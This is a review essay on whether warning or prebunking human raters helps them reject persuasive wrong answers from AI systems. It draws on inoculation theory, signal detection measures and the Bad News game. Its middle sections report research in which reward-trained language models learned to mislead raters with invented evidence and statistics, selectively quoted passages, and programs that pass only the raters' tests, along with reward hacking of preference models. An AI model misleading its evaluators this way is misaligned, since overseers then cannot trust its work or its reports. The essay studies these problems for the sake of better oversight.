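# Warning human raters about persuasive wrong answers: whether prebunking improves their judgement

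## Raters, persuasive wrong answers and what a warning can change

Prebunking shows people a weakened example of a misleading message, with an explanation of what is wrong with it, before they meet the message at full strength. Psychologists first used the method to protect everyday beliefs against persuasion, and now use it mostly against online misinformation. It may also be useful in AI development, where companies pay raters to grade or compare chatbot answers and use their judgements to train and evaluate the systems. Raters sometimes approve persuasive wrong answers, which are incorrect but look right because of their fluency, confidence, argument or citations. Warning raters about such answers would cost very little. It is less clear whether a warning would help them tell right answers from wrong ones or only make them approve fewer answers of both kinds. Most of the evidence comes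 from research on fake news, computer advice and juries rather than AI training.

### From judgements to training pressure

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer starts with a language model that can already predict text and trains it further on good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or safety there is often no single correct one. So the developer also asks raters to judge the model's own answers, usually by choosing the better of two. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a number predicting how much raters would approve. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model over many rounds so that its answers get higher numbers. The reward model scores these answers in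 place of the raters, who never read most of them.

A single judgement contains little information. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. A user asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious, and the data don't show which of these properties led to the choice. Even with thousands of judgements, a reward model can pick out correctness only if raters tend to prefer correct answers. If they approve confident answers whether or not they are right, the model will reward confidence itself.

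The quantity that the developer maximises in the last step is typically

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, and E stands for the average over many questions and answers. KL measures how far the trained model π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include this penalty because a model that moves too far may score well by exploiting flaws in the reward model. No term in the formula measures truth directly, so a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one only to the extent that the reward model can distinguish them.

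In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward model's score kept rising during training, while results on MindEval, a separate test of quality, rose at first and then fell. The researchers trained a new reward model on examples of the behaviour that had exploited the old one, but the same pattern returned, mostly through different behaviour. In other experiments, language models trained this way became better at misleading their raters.

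*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well crowdworkers spot factual errors in answers written in different tones. The researchers told several language models which tone to use and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers, who could use Wikipedia or Google to check the answers. The researchers also checked a subset themselves. When the models were told to sound authoritative and persuasive, crowdworkers marked 2.2 percent of the answers as factually wrong, while the researchers marked 24.6 percent. The figures were 4.3 and 20.3 percent with no instruction about tone, and 7.1 and 12.5 percent when the models were told to sound cautious and uncertain. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about a tenth of the faulty assertive answers, a fifth of the ordinary ones and somewhat more than half of the cautious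 ones. The comparison is rough, since the researchers checked fewer answers than the crowdworkers did and are not a neutral standard, but the gap is large.

Factual errors also had little effect on the overall quality scores that a separate group of crowdworkers gave, whereas refusals to answer lowered those scores most.

The evidence on other cues is more mixed. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. In some 800 conversations analysed more closely, supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), and citations irrelevant to the claim were associated almost as strongly (0.273). These are correlations, and the voters were unpaid. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found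 a different pattern among 102 researchers who judged answers to scientific questions and could open the sources. With length and variety of sources held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. A similar increase in the diversity of sources made an answer 1.8 points more likely to win. A warning that citations impress people too much would fit the public voters better than these researchers.

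Confidence is also a difficult cue to interpret. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared the scores reward models gave the same answer when it stated high or low confidence, and every model tested tended to favour high confidence. That comparison cannot separate a reward for certainty from a penalty for doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the two separately and found a heavy penalty for hedging words. In the human judgements it examined, words of certainty were slightly more common in the answers raters rejected. If this holds generally, "do not mark an answer down for admitting doubt" would be a better warning than "do not trust confident answers".

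The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", the preference for a fluent wrong answer, as a common error in such data. Its remedies are fact-checking, expert raters and answers tied to retrieved documents. Warnings are attractive mainly because they cost less than any of these.

### McGuire's inoculation experiments

The idea of preparing people for a misleading message goes back to the American psychologist William McGuire. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) considered truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone argues against them. People hold truisms confidently but give them up easily when someone argues against them. McGuire compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has no resistance to disease. Exposing people to a weakened version of the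 opposing argument should then work like a vaccine.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes the two parts of the treatment. People must first experience a threat, which means realising that their belief is open to attack. An explicit forewarning can produce this threat, and so can seeing a counterargument. The second part, refutational pre-emption, presents weak counterarguments and refutes each one. The threat motivates people to defend their belief, and the refutation gives them material and an example of how to do it.

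In the 1961 experiment, 168 students read short essays about four health truisms, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, and then rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 without any attack and 9.94 after an essay attacking the belief. It was 12.16 when students had first read a refutation of the arguments used in the attack. The refutation gave no protection against different arguments (9.96) unless students had also read arguments supporting the belief. With both, the average was about 11.25. Supporting arguments alone produced the strongest belief before an attack (13.48) but little resistance to it, so how sure people feel after a treatment is a poor guide to how well it has prepared them.

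The failure to protect people against new arguments matters for AI training, where the wrong answers keep changing as the model changes. McGuire's explanation was that people may have needed time to think of a defence. In two earlier experiments, which left days between the refutation and the attack, people did resist new arguments.

The basic effect has been replicated. McGuire published the first inoculation experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis, and Fransen and colleagues repeated it with 679 Dutch students. The attack came two to seven days after the treatment. Belief then fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. For one of the two truisms, about antibiotics, the difference between inoculated and untreated students was not statistically significant.

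Raters have a different task from McGuire's students, who already held the belief being tested. The experiment counted it as a success if they kept that belief. One of the four truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which is no longer standard medical advice. A treatment that protects this belief against bad arguments may also protect it against good ones, and measuring resistance doesn't show whether it does. Raters often have no opinion on the question and have to find out whether the answer is right. Fransen and colleagues similarly distinguish inoculation in McGuire's sense, which strengthens a belief on a particular topic, from the newer kind, which teaches people to recognise manipulation in general.

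### Four things a rater can be given

A developer who wants to prepare raters can choose among four treatments. The examples in the table are invented and concern answers with citations.

| Treatment | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | A statement that answers may be wrong | "Some of these answers contain errors." |
| Warning about a named cue | A statement that a particular feature can mislead | "A citation does not prove that the source supports the claim." |
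| Passive prebunking | A warning, a weakened example and an explanation, to read or watch | A short video shows an answer that cites an unrelated article and points out the mismatch. |
| Active prebunking | The same material, with something to do | The rater opens the sources of five practice answers and marks the claims that they do not support. |

A bare warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it can only improve a rater's judgement indirectly, by getting the rater to read more carefully or look something up. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined psychology experiments in which people learned that someone was about to try to persuade them, excluding inoculation studies. After receiving the message, people who had been warned strengthened their own view and resisted the message more than people who hadn't. Before receiving it, though, warned people moved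 towards the message's position on topics that mattered little to them, which Wood and Quinn explain as a way to avoid feeling gullible later. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so resistance seems the likelier reaction. But people who resist are defending their own opinion, so they can resist true messages as well as false ones.

Naming a cue directs raters' attention to it. Hosking and colleagues saw something like this when they asked one group of crowdworkers to look for a list of errors before giving an overall score. Their scores followed the errors they had marked more closely than did the scores of people who had not seen the list. This suggests the list changed what raters weighed, but it does not show that they marked the right errors.

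*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of passive prebunking, a 19-second video placed in the feeds of young Instagram users in Britain. The video warned of emotional manipulation and showed a made-up headline linking yoga to a terrifying cancer. Active prebunking often takes the form of a game, such as Bad News, in which the player produces fake news. *Inoculation hesitancy* (Johnson and Madsen, 2024) cites research suggesting that games without feedback may mostly make players more sceptical of everything, including accurate information. Quizzes with corrections can counter this by showing players which of their suspicions were mistaken.

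Johnson and Madsen also surveyed 151 Americans. On average, respondents thought they were better than other people at detecting misinformation and expected training to help others more than themselves. If raters think the same way, some will assume a warning is meant for their colleagues.

### Better judgement or more distrust

Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory, which assumes that every answer leaves the rater with a stronger or weaker impression of being right. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average, but they overlap with wrong ones. The rater approves any answer whose impression is above some threshold. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, corresponds to the distance between the two groups. Response bias, the general readiness to accept or reject answers, corresponds to the position of the threshold. Batailler,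 Brannon and colleagues (2021) argue for using this distinction in fake news research in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, give an example from marking student essays. Higham moved from Canada, where the average mark was about 70 percent, to Britain, where it was about 62 percent, and had to re-mark a first batch of essays. The marks went down, but Higham's opinion of which essays were good had not changed.

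Two rates are enough to measure both effects. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that a rater accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means that the rater accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, and a higher value means better discrimination. The value of c measures response bias. It is negative for a lenient rater and rises as the rater becomes more conservative, accepting fewer answers, both right and wrong.

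In an invented example, raters see 100 right and 100 wrong answers, all written confidently. One group gets no warning, a second gets warning A, and a third gets warning B.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 85 | 55 | 65% | 0.91 | −0.58 |
| Warning A | 70 | 35 | 67.5% | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| Warning B | 85 | 35 | 75% | 1.42 | −0.33 |

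With warning A, raters approve 20 fewer wrong answers and the share of correct decisions rises, but d′ does not change. Raters have only raised their threshold, so they also approve 15 fewer right answers. Accuracy rose because the unwarned raters were too lenient for a set in which half the answers were wrong. If 90 percent of the answers had been right, the same change of threshold would have reduced accuracy from 81 to 69.5 percent. With warning B, raters reject as many wrong answers as with A but approve as many right ones as unwarned raters do, so discrimination has improved. They have also become somewhat more conservative, since they approve fewer answers in total. A fall in approved errors or a small rise in accuracy therefore does not prove that discrimination has improved. Confirming the gain under B would take more data, because with 200 independent judgements in each group the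 standard error of the difference in d′ is about 0.28, and a gain of 0.51 just misses the usual level of statistical significance.

A warning's effect also depends on the mix of answers. Every answer in this example is confident, so a warning against trusting confidence cannot help raters tell right answers from wrong ones unless it leads them to check. It could help more in a set that also contains hesitant answers. If the confident answers in that set are no more likely to be right, raters who stop counting confidence in an answer's favour remove a source of error.

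Many experiments do not allow this calculation. In the Instagram study, 60 percent of users who had seen the video recognised the manipulation in a test headline, compared with 38 percent of those who had not. But the study used only one headline, which was manipulative, so users who had become suspicious of all headlines would have produced the same result.

The formula for d′ also assumes that raters' impressions of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. Researchers can rely less on this assumption if people give graded ratings, say from 1 to 7. They count only answers rated 7 as accepted, then those rated 6 or 7, and so on down the scale, calculating the hit rate and false-alarm rate each time. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing produces a straight diagonal with an area of 0.5 beneath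 it. Better discrimination bends the curve further above the diagonal, and the area grows towards 1. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the invented case, it would be about 0.84 with warning B and about 0.74 without a warning. It would also be about 0.74 with warning A, which moves raters to another point on the same curve.

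Misinformation researchers often use a simpler measure, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Higham and colleagues tested it on a hypothetical group with fixed discrimination, changing only how the group used a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.997 at first, 1.184 when the group became more conservative and 2.180 when it used mostly the extreme ratings, while the area under the ROC curve hardly changed. If a study reports only this difference, a change in rating habits may look like an improvement in judgement.

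Raters may work for weeks, and a warning that affects only the first hour's grading will leave most of the training data unchanged. Some researchers therefore add a booster, a short repetition or test meant to keep the effect from fading. Any experiment on warnings, whether with raters, newspaper readers or jurors, has to measure whether discrimination changed, whether response bias changed, and whether the effect lasted.

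## What people who grade AI answers are told, and how often they are fooled

Raters already have to read written instructions, so a warning would add only a few sentences. Developers keep most of these instructions private. In the public ones, they tell raters to value accuracy but write little about what makes a wrong answer look right.

### Instructions to raters

The best-documented instructions are those for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and published part of its instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI asked the raters who graded the finished models to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Truthful meant accurate and not misleading. Its examples of untruthful answers were summaries with invented details and answers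 that made clearly false claims, such as that Hillary Clinton had served time in prison. The published excerpt has no advice about confident tone, fluent writing or citations. Its only example involving certainty is about too much doubt, and says that a model asked why Clinton went to jail should correct the question rather than reply that the matter is unclear.

Those rules applied to the final evaluation. While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truth and harmlessness. Even in the evaluation, raters could prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more truthful one, unless the subject was something like medical or legal advice. A rater who followed these rules might prefer an answer containing an error without believing the error. Warning that rater about persuasive wrong answers would change little unless OpenAI also changed the priorities.

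More recent guidelines allow some checking. Under those that the chip company Nvidia published in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters score two answers on five scales, explain their scores in writing, and may use a search engine to check facts. Search Engine Land obtained a confidential 170-page document, dated January 2025, in which Apple has raters judge a digital assistant's replies on truthfulness, harmfulness, conciseness and overall satisfaction. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* reports that Apple had issued two earlier versions since September 2024, with only small differences between them.

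Explicit advice about misleading cues is easier to find in instructions for AI judges, the language models that some developers use in place of human raters. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, instructed its AI judge not to let an answer's length affect its verdict. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the AI judge's lowest honesty grade is "Confidently Incorrect", one step below the grade for wrong answers that express uncertainty. A judge can apply a rubric like this correctly only if it notices that the answer is wrong.

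Human annotators in *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) received something closer to a warning. Before they evaluated 15 sets of AI answers, they read a list of manipulative tactics with a short definition of each. The list included false credentials (made-up or overstated claims of expertise) and false claims that most people agree. Every annotator saw the list, so the results don't show whether reading it helped. No developer appears to have published a test of such wording on its raters.

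Raters also need enough time to follow an instruction such as "open every source". *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes press interviews with people who rate answers for Google's Gemini through outside contractors. One said they chose whichever of two answers fitted the guidelines better and noted any violations. In 2023 a worker at another contractor wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Gemini's predecessor "faulty" and "dangerous". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure as a common cause of bad ratings, because hurried raters may fall back on superficial features. It also recommends an "unsure" option, so that raters who can't tell which answer is better don't have to guess.

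### Errors, confident wording and missing feedback

Raters make many mistakes even when no one is trying to mislead them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 online workers check single sentences from Gemini's answers, which they could research on the web. The workers agreed with carefully made reference labels 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence agreed 80.6 percent of the time.

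Jain and colleagues then gave raters an AI fact-checker. Raters who saw its verdicts and confidence scores tended to follow it when it was wrong, but those who saw only its search results and quotations did not. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had similarly found that people given a wrong AI explanation checked claims less accurately than people who had no help. Both experiments suggest that showing raters the evidence is safer than showing them an argument about it, though a persuasive wrong answer already contains an argument.

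An AI answer's wording affects whether people rely on it even before they see any argument. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual speakers difficult geography questions with only the opening of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on it about 65 percent of the time. The rate was 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German, 66 percent in English and 79 percent in Japanese.

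Whether people rely too much on confident wording depends on how often the model is wrong when it sounds certain. In a separate test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was wrong in about 15 percent of the answers it gave with strong certainty, compared with 49 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these error rates by how often people relied on wording that expressed certainty. They estimated that people would accept a confident wrong answer nearly 10 percent of the time with GPT-4o and about 40 percent with Llama. Since the participants never saw the answers themselves, the experiment measures the effect of the wording and can't show how well people would have judged the content.

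People rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on emphatic ones, so a warning about emphatic language would miss the wording people trust most. Bilingual people also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so a warning that works for English-speaking raters may need different wording in other languages.

Raters may not learn caution on the job, because they rarely find out which of their judgements were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such feedback matters. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much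 participants had come to trust the assistant. When participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and those that had always been wrong 21 percent. Without that feedback the figures were 38 and 48 percent, so people hadn't noticed which assistants were misleading them.

The consent form, at least in the first experiment, told participants that the study involved some deception but did not identify the assistant as the source. Participants still tended to trust the assistant at first. Jones and colleagues found that reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This is a reason to warn raters, since experience alone may never make them cautious, but also to doubt that a general warning can replace feedback on particular answers.

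General scepticism can help in some settings. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked an AI system's labels on tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they caught more of the system's errors. But this is a correlation, and people who dislike AI may differ in other ways from people made suspicious by a warning.

The same experiment showed how easily response bias can change. Some annotators had to supply a correction whenever they marked a label as wrong. They marked fewer labels as wrong, missed more real errors and raised fewer false objections. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66. This looks like a greater readiness to accept labels, caused by the extra work of rejecting one. A developer who adds a warning and also requires a written reason for every rejection may push raters in opposite directions.

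### A model trained to win approval

Most of these experiments used AI systems that had not been trained on the approval of people like the participants. Raters face a harder problem, because training on their approval may favour the errors they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

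Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could see the passage beside the argument. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after training. For the reading task they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on public votes between chatbots. For programming they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly write a few simple tests.

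The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made them much better at getting wrong answers approved. Wen and colleagues call the false-alarm rate the false positive rate.

| Task and source of reward | False-alarm rate before training | After | Share of all judgements wrong before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
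| Reading, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper reports increases of 24.1 and 18.3 percent in the first and third rows, but these figures are percentage points. Raters in the first row ended up worse than a coin toss.

The raters there probably became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. Their approval of all answers rose by only 6.0 points, far less than their approval of wrong ones. Since the share of right answers hardly changed, the raters must have approved fewer of them. This inference is slightly rough, because Wen and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If it holds, a warning that merely made raters stricter would not restore their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

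Wen and colleagues read the answers and the raters' comments to see what training had changed. The reading model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and included made-up statistics, and the model picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong choice. It contradicted itself less often, and its errors about cause and effect were harder to spot. The trained programming model produced wrong programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that raters looked for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that a rater had written but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but raters could easily see what was wrong with it.

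The paper does not describe warning raters about persuasive wrong answers. Raters practised on ten examples, and the researchers dismissed those who did badly, especially people who blindly agreed with the model's arguments. This left 35 of 45 raters for the reading task. In the programming task, 10 of 20 remained after the researchers removed people who cheated or were careless. An unselected group might have done worse. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model. They had a reason to be careful because they earned more for correct judgements, $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task.

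The raters were also trying hard. In the reading task they used the full three minutes whichever version of the model had written the answer, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Telling such people to be careful would probably add little, but more specific advice might help. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long to read properly in three minutes, but a rater could check whether a quotation appears in the passage. Programmers could be told to include large or unusual inputs in their tests. Nobody has tested either piece of advice on these answers.

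Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how the misleading answers came about. They inspected the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. During training, the program cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, usually too few to answer the question, and the reward model was not given the passage. The language model therefore often could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could reward little besides a convincing argument. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98 percent of its answers.

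The critics then corrected one of the three setups, the reading task with public votes. They supplied the full passages, switched to a language model that could handle them and let it reason before answering. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the cut passages alone can't explain it. The critics did not repeat the part with human raters. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and question only whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

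Wen's team replied that many developers with limited computing power also cut long texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The second argument reasonably describes hurried raters, but the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its training as standard.

The dispute affects the experiment's findings about AI training more than its findings about raters. Experienced, paid raters accepted between 48 and 70 percent of the wrong answers from the trained models, and 30 to 47 percent even from models without the disputed training. The size of the increase is a poor guide to what an ordinary developer should expect, but the answers would still make good material for testing a warning.

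### Judges who knew they might be misled

The untrained reading model had learned to argue by imitating transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which the judges did know that they might hear arguments for a wrong answer. That experiment, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), used the same kind of reading questions, but the judge could not see the story. In one version, the judge questioned a single adviser who had read the story and could reveal short quotations from it. The adviser had a 50 percent chance of having to argue for the wrong answer, and the researchers told the judges this.

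With human advisers, judges chose the right answer 74 percent of the time. Dishonest advisers deceived them in 40 percent of cases. If half the advisers were honest, judges must have believed about 88 percent of the honest ones. With GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the adviser, judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74 percent when it argued for the right one.

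Treating a judge's agreement with the adviser as acceptance gives the measures of discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), calculated here from the published percentages:

| Adviser | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 |

The difference in d′ could easily be due to chance, since there were only 96 sessions with human advisers and 76 with GPT-4. The difference in c is clearer. All the judges had been told that the adviser would be wrong half the time, yet they believed human advisers too often, in about 64 percent of cases, and GPT-4 too rarely, in about 44 percent. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough to be noticed, and that judges never fully trusted it even when it was honest. Later models argue much better, so raters today may be closer to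 the first row.

The experiment had no group of unwarned judges, and its judges received far more than a warning, so it can't show what the warning achieved. The 19 participants served as both advisers and judges, and most came from a university debating team. They learned the correct answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. These meetings produced advice such as asking for the text around a quotation, or asking the AI adviser about the other answer. This training was closer to active inoculation with feedback than to a written warning in a guideline, and human advisers still deceived the judges in four cases out of ten.

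This may be because knowing that an adviser could be lying doesn't give the judge the evidence they need. In 52 percent of the wrong judgements with human advisers, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest one. Judges were more accurate, at 84 percent, when two human advisers argued for opposite answers and each could expose the other's mistakes.

Researchers have also reminded crowd workers about their own biases. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, describes an early study in which workers tried to detect bias in material on various topics, and compares the results with the workers' own opinions. *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), by the same researchers, reports a test of reminders meant to reduce the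 influence of those opinions. Workers can try to set their own opinions aside, but that would not help a rater who believes an invented statistic, so success with such reminders would be weak evidence that warnings against persuasive wrong answers work.

No published experiment appears to have randomly warned some raters of AI answers and not others, then compared how many right and wrong answers each group approved. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, since Wen and colleagues already had the raters, the answers and the correct labels. Until someone runs it, the evidence has to come from people doing only partly similar tasks.

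## The Bad News game and the dispute over discrimination

Bad News, the best-known example of active inoculation, is a free browser game meant to protect people against misinformation by having them produce it. More than a million people have played it. In many experiments on the game, players rated both true and false headlines, so researchers can check whether players became better at telling the two apart, which is called discrimination, or only more suspicious of both. Psychologists at the University of Cambridge, including the game's creators, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, hold that discrimination improves, while a group at the University of Southampton holds that players mostly become more suspicious.

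### How the game works

The player runs a fake news business and tries to gain as many followers as possible without losing credibility. The game shows posts that look like tweets and lets the player choose what to do next, such as which of several false stories to share. One meter counts followers and another tracks credibility. The game rewards players for using the misleading techniques it teaches and nudges those who avoid them towards using them. A player whose credibility falls to zero loses.

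Each of the six levels teaches one technique, and the player earns a badge for using it. The techniques are discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling, which means provoking outrage. The game takes about 15 minutes. A shorter related game, Go Viral!, covers three techniques in about five minutes and deals only with COVID-19.

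In McGuire's theory, the made-up stories are the weakened dose. McGuire's essays defended one belief at a time, whereas Bad News is supposed to protect players against any false story that uses one of the six techniques. Its creators call it a "broad-spectrum vaccine against misinformation". Raters would also need this broad protection.

### The first results

Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) placed an optional survey inside the game. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five headlines before and after playing, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings of the three false headlines fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true ones changed by at most 0.04. Roozenbeek and van der Linden concluded that the game builds resistance to misinformation without making people doubt real news.

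Basol and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with more headlines and a comparison group that played Tetris. They found that false headlines lost more credibility among people who had played Bad News, and called this "clear evidence in support of the intervention". In a later paper on Go Viral!, Basol's team noted that such games sometimes reduce belief in true news as well. They thought this effect was small and variable enough to be explained by the particular headlines used rather than by general scepticism.

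The Cambridge group has continued to report good results. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) found that inoculation through a game made people better at distinguishing true from false news and less susceptible to misinformation, whether or not the publisher shared their politics. But their paper, like the earlier ones, compared average ratings, which can change just because people use the scale differently.

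### The Southampton reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, went back to the raw data of five papers, four on Bad News and one on Go Viral!. They measured each person's discrimination by the area under the ROC curve. For response bias they used

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − H·F] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + H·F]

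where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The result runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to +1 for someone who rejects everything. For the invented raters in the first section, it would be −0.75 without a warning and −0.11 with warning A, which only made them stricter. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated B″D at each cut-off on the seven-point scale and took the average. Unlike d′ and c, neither of their measures assumes that people's impressions follow normal curves.

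Participants in Basol's 2020 experiment rated 18 false headlines and 3 true ones, but the published paper did not mention the true ones. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them, discrimination had barely changed among people who played Bad News (d = 0.09, where d is the size of a change in standard deviations), but response bias had become clearly more conservative (d = 0.47). Neither measure changed significantly among people who played Tetris. Bad News players had lowered their ratings of true headlines as well as false ones, which could not be seen from the false headlines alone.

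Including true headlines does not help if everyone already knows they are true. In the 2019 survey, the two true headlines were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players rated these 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game. The researchers had made up the false headlines, including one about a pay dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*. Someone who has become suspicious of everything may doubt the *Game of Thrones* story but will still remember hearing about the wall. The gap between true and false ratings then grows even if the person has learned nothing about telling them apart. The reanalysis did find a small gain in discrimination in this survey (d = 0.17), but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think the famous headlines may have produced it. The gain was not significant in Basol's study, which used more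 obscure true headlines, such as one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl.

A test of warnings for raters could have the same flaw. If the right answers in the test are common knowledge, a warning that only makes raters more distrustful will seem to improve their judgement.

The reanalysis also covered experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), who compared two sets of headlines, and by Maertens and colleagues (2021), who followed players over time. The table shows the averages for the Bad News experiments. The post-game figures for Maertens combine several later tests.

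| Experiment and group | People | Area under the ROC curve, before and after | B″D, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden, Bad News | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Basol, Bad News | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Basol, Tetris | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Roozenbeek, headline set A, Bad News | 480 | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.21, 0.36 |
| Roozenbeek, headline set B, Bad News | 480 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.14, 0.17 |
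| Maertens, first experiment, Bad News | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Maertens, first experiment, Tetris | 60 | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| Maertens, second experiment, Bad News | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| Maertens, second experiment, Tetris | 56 | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.01, 0.03 |

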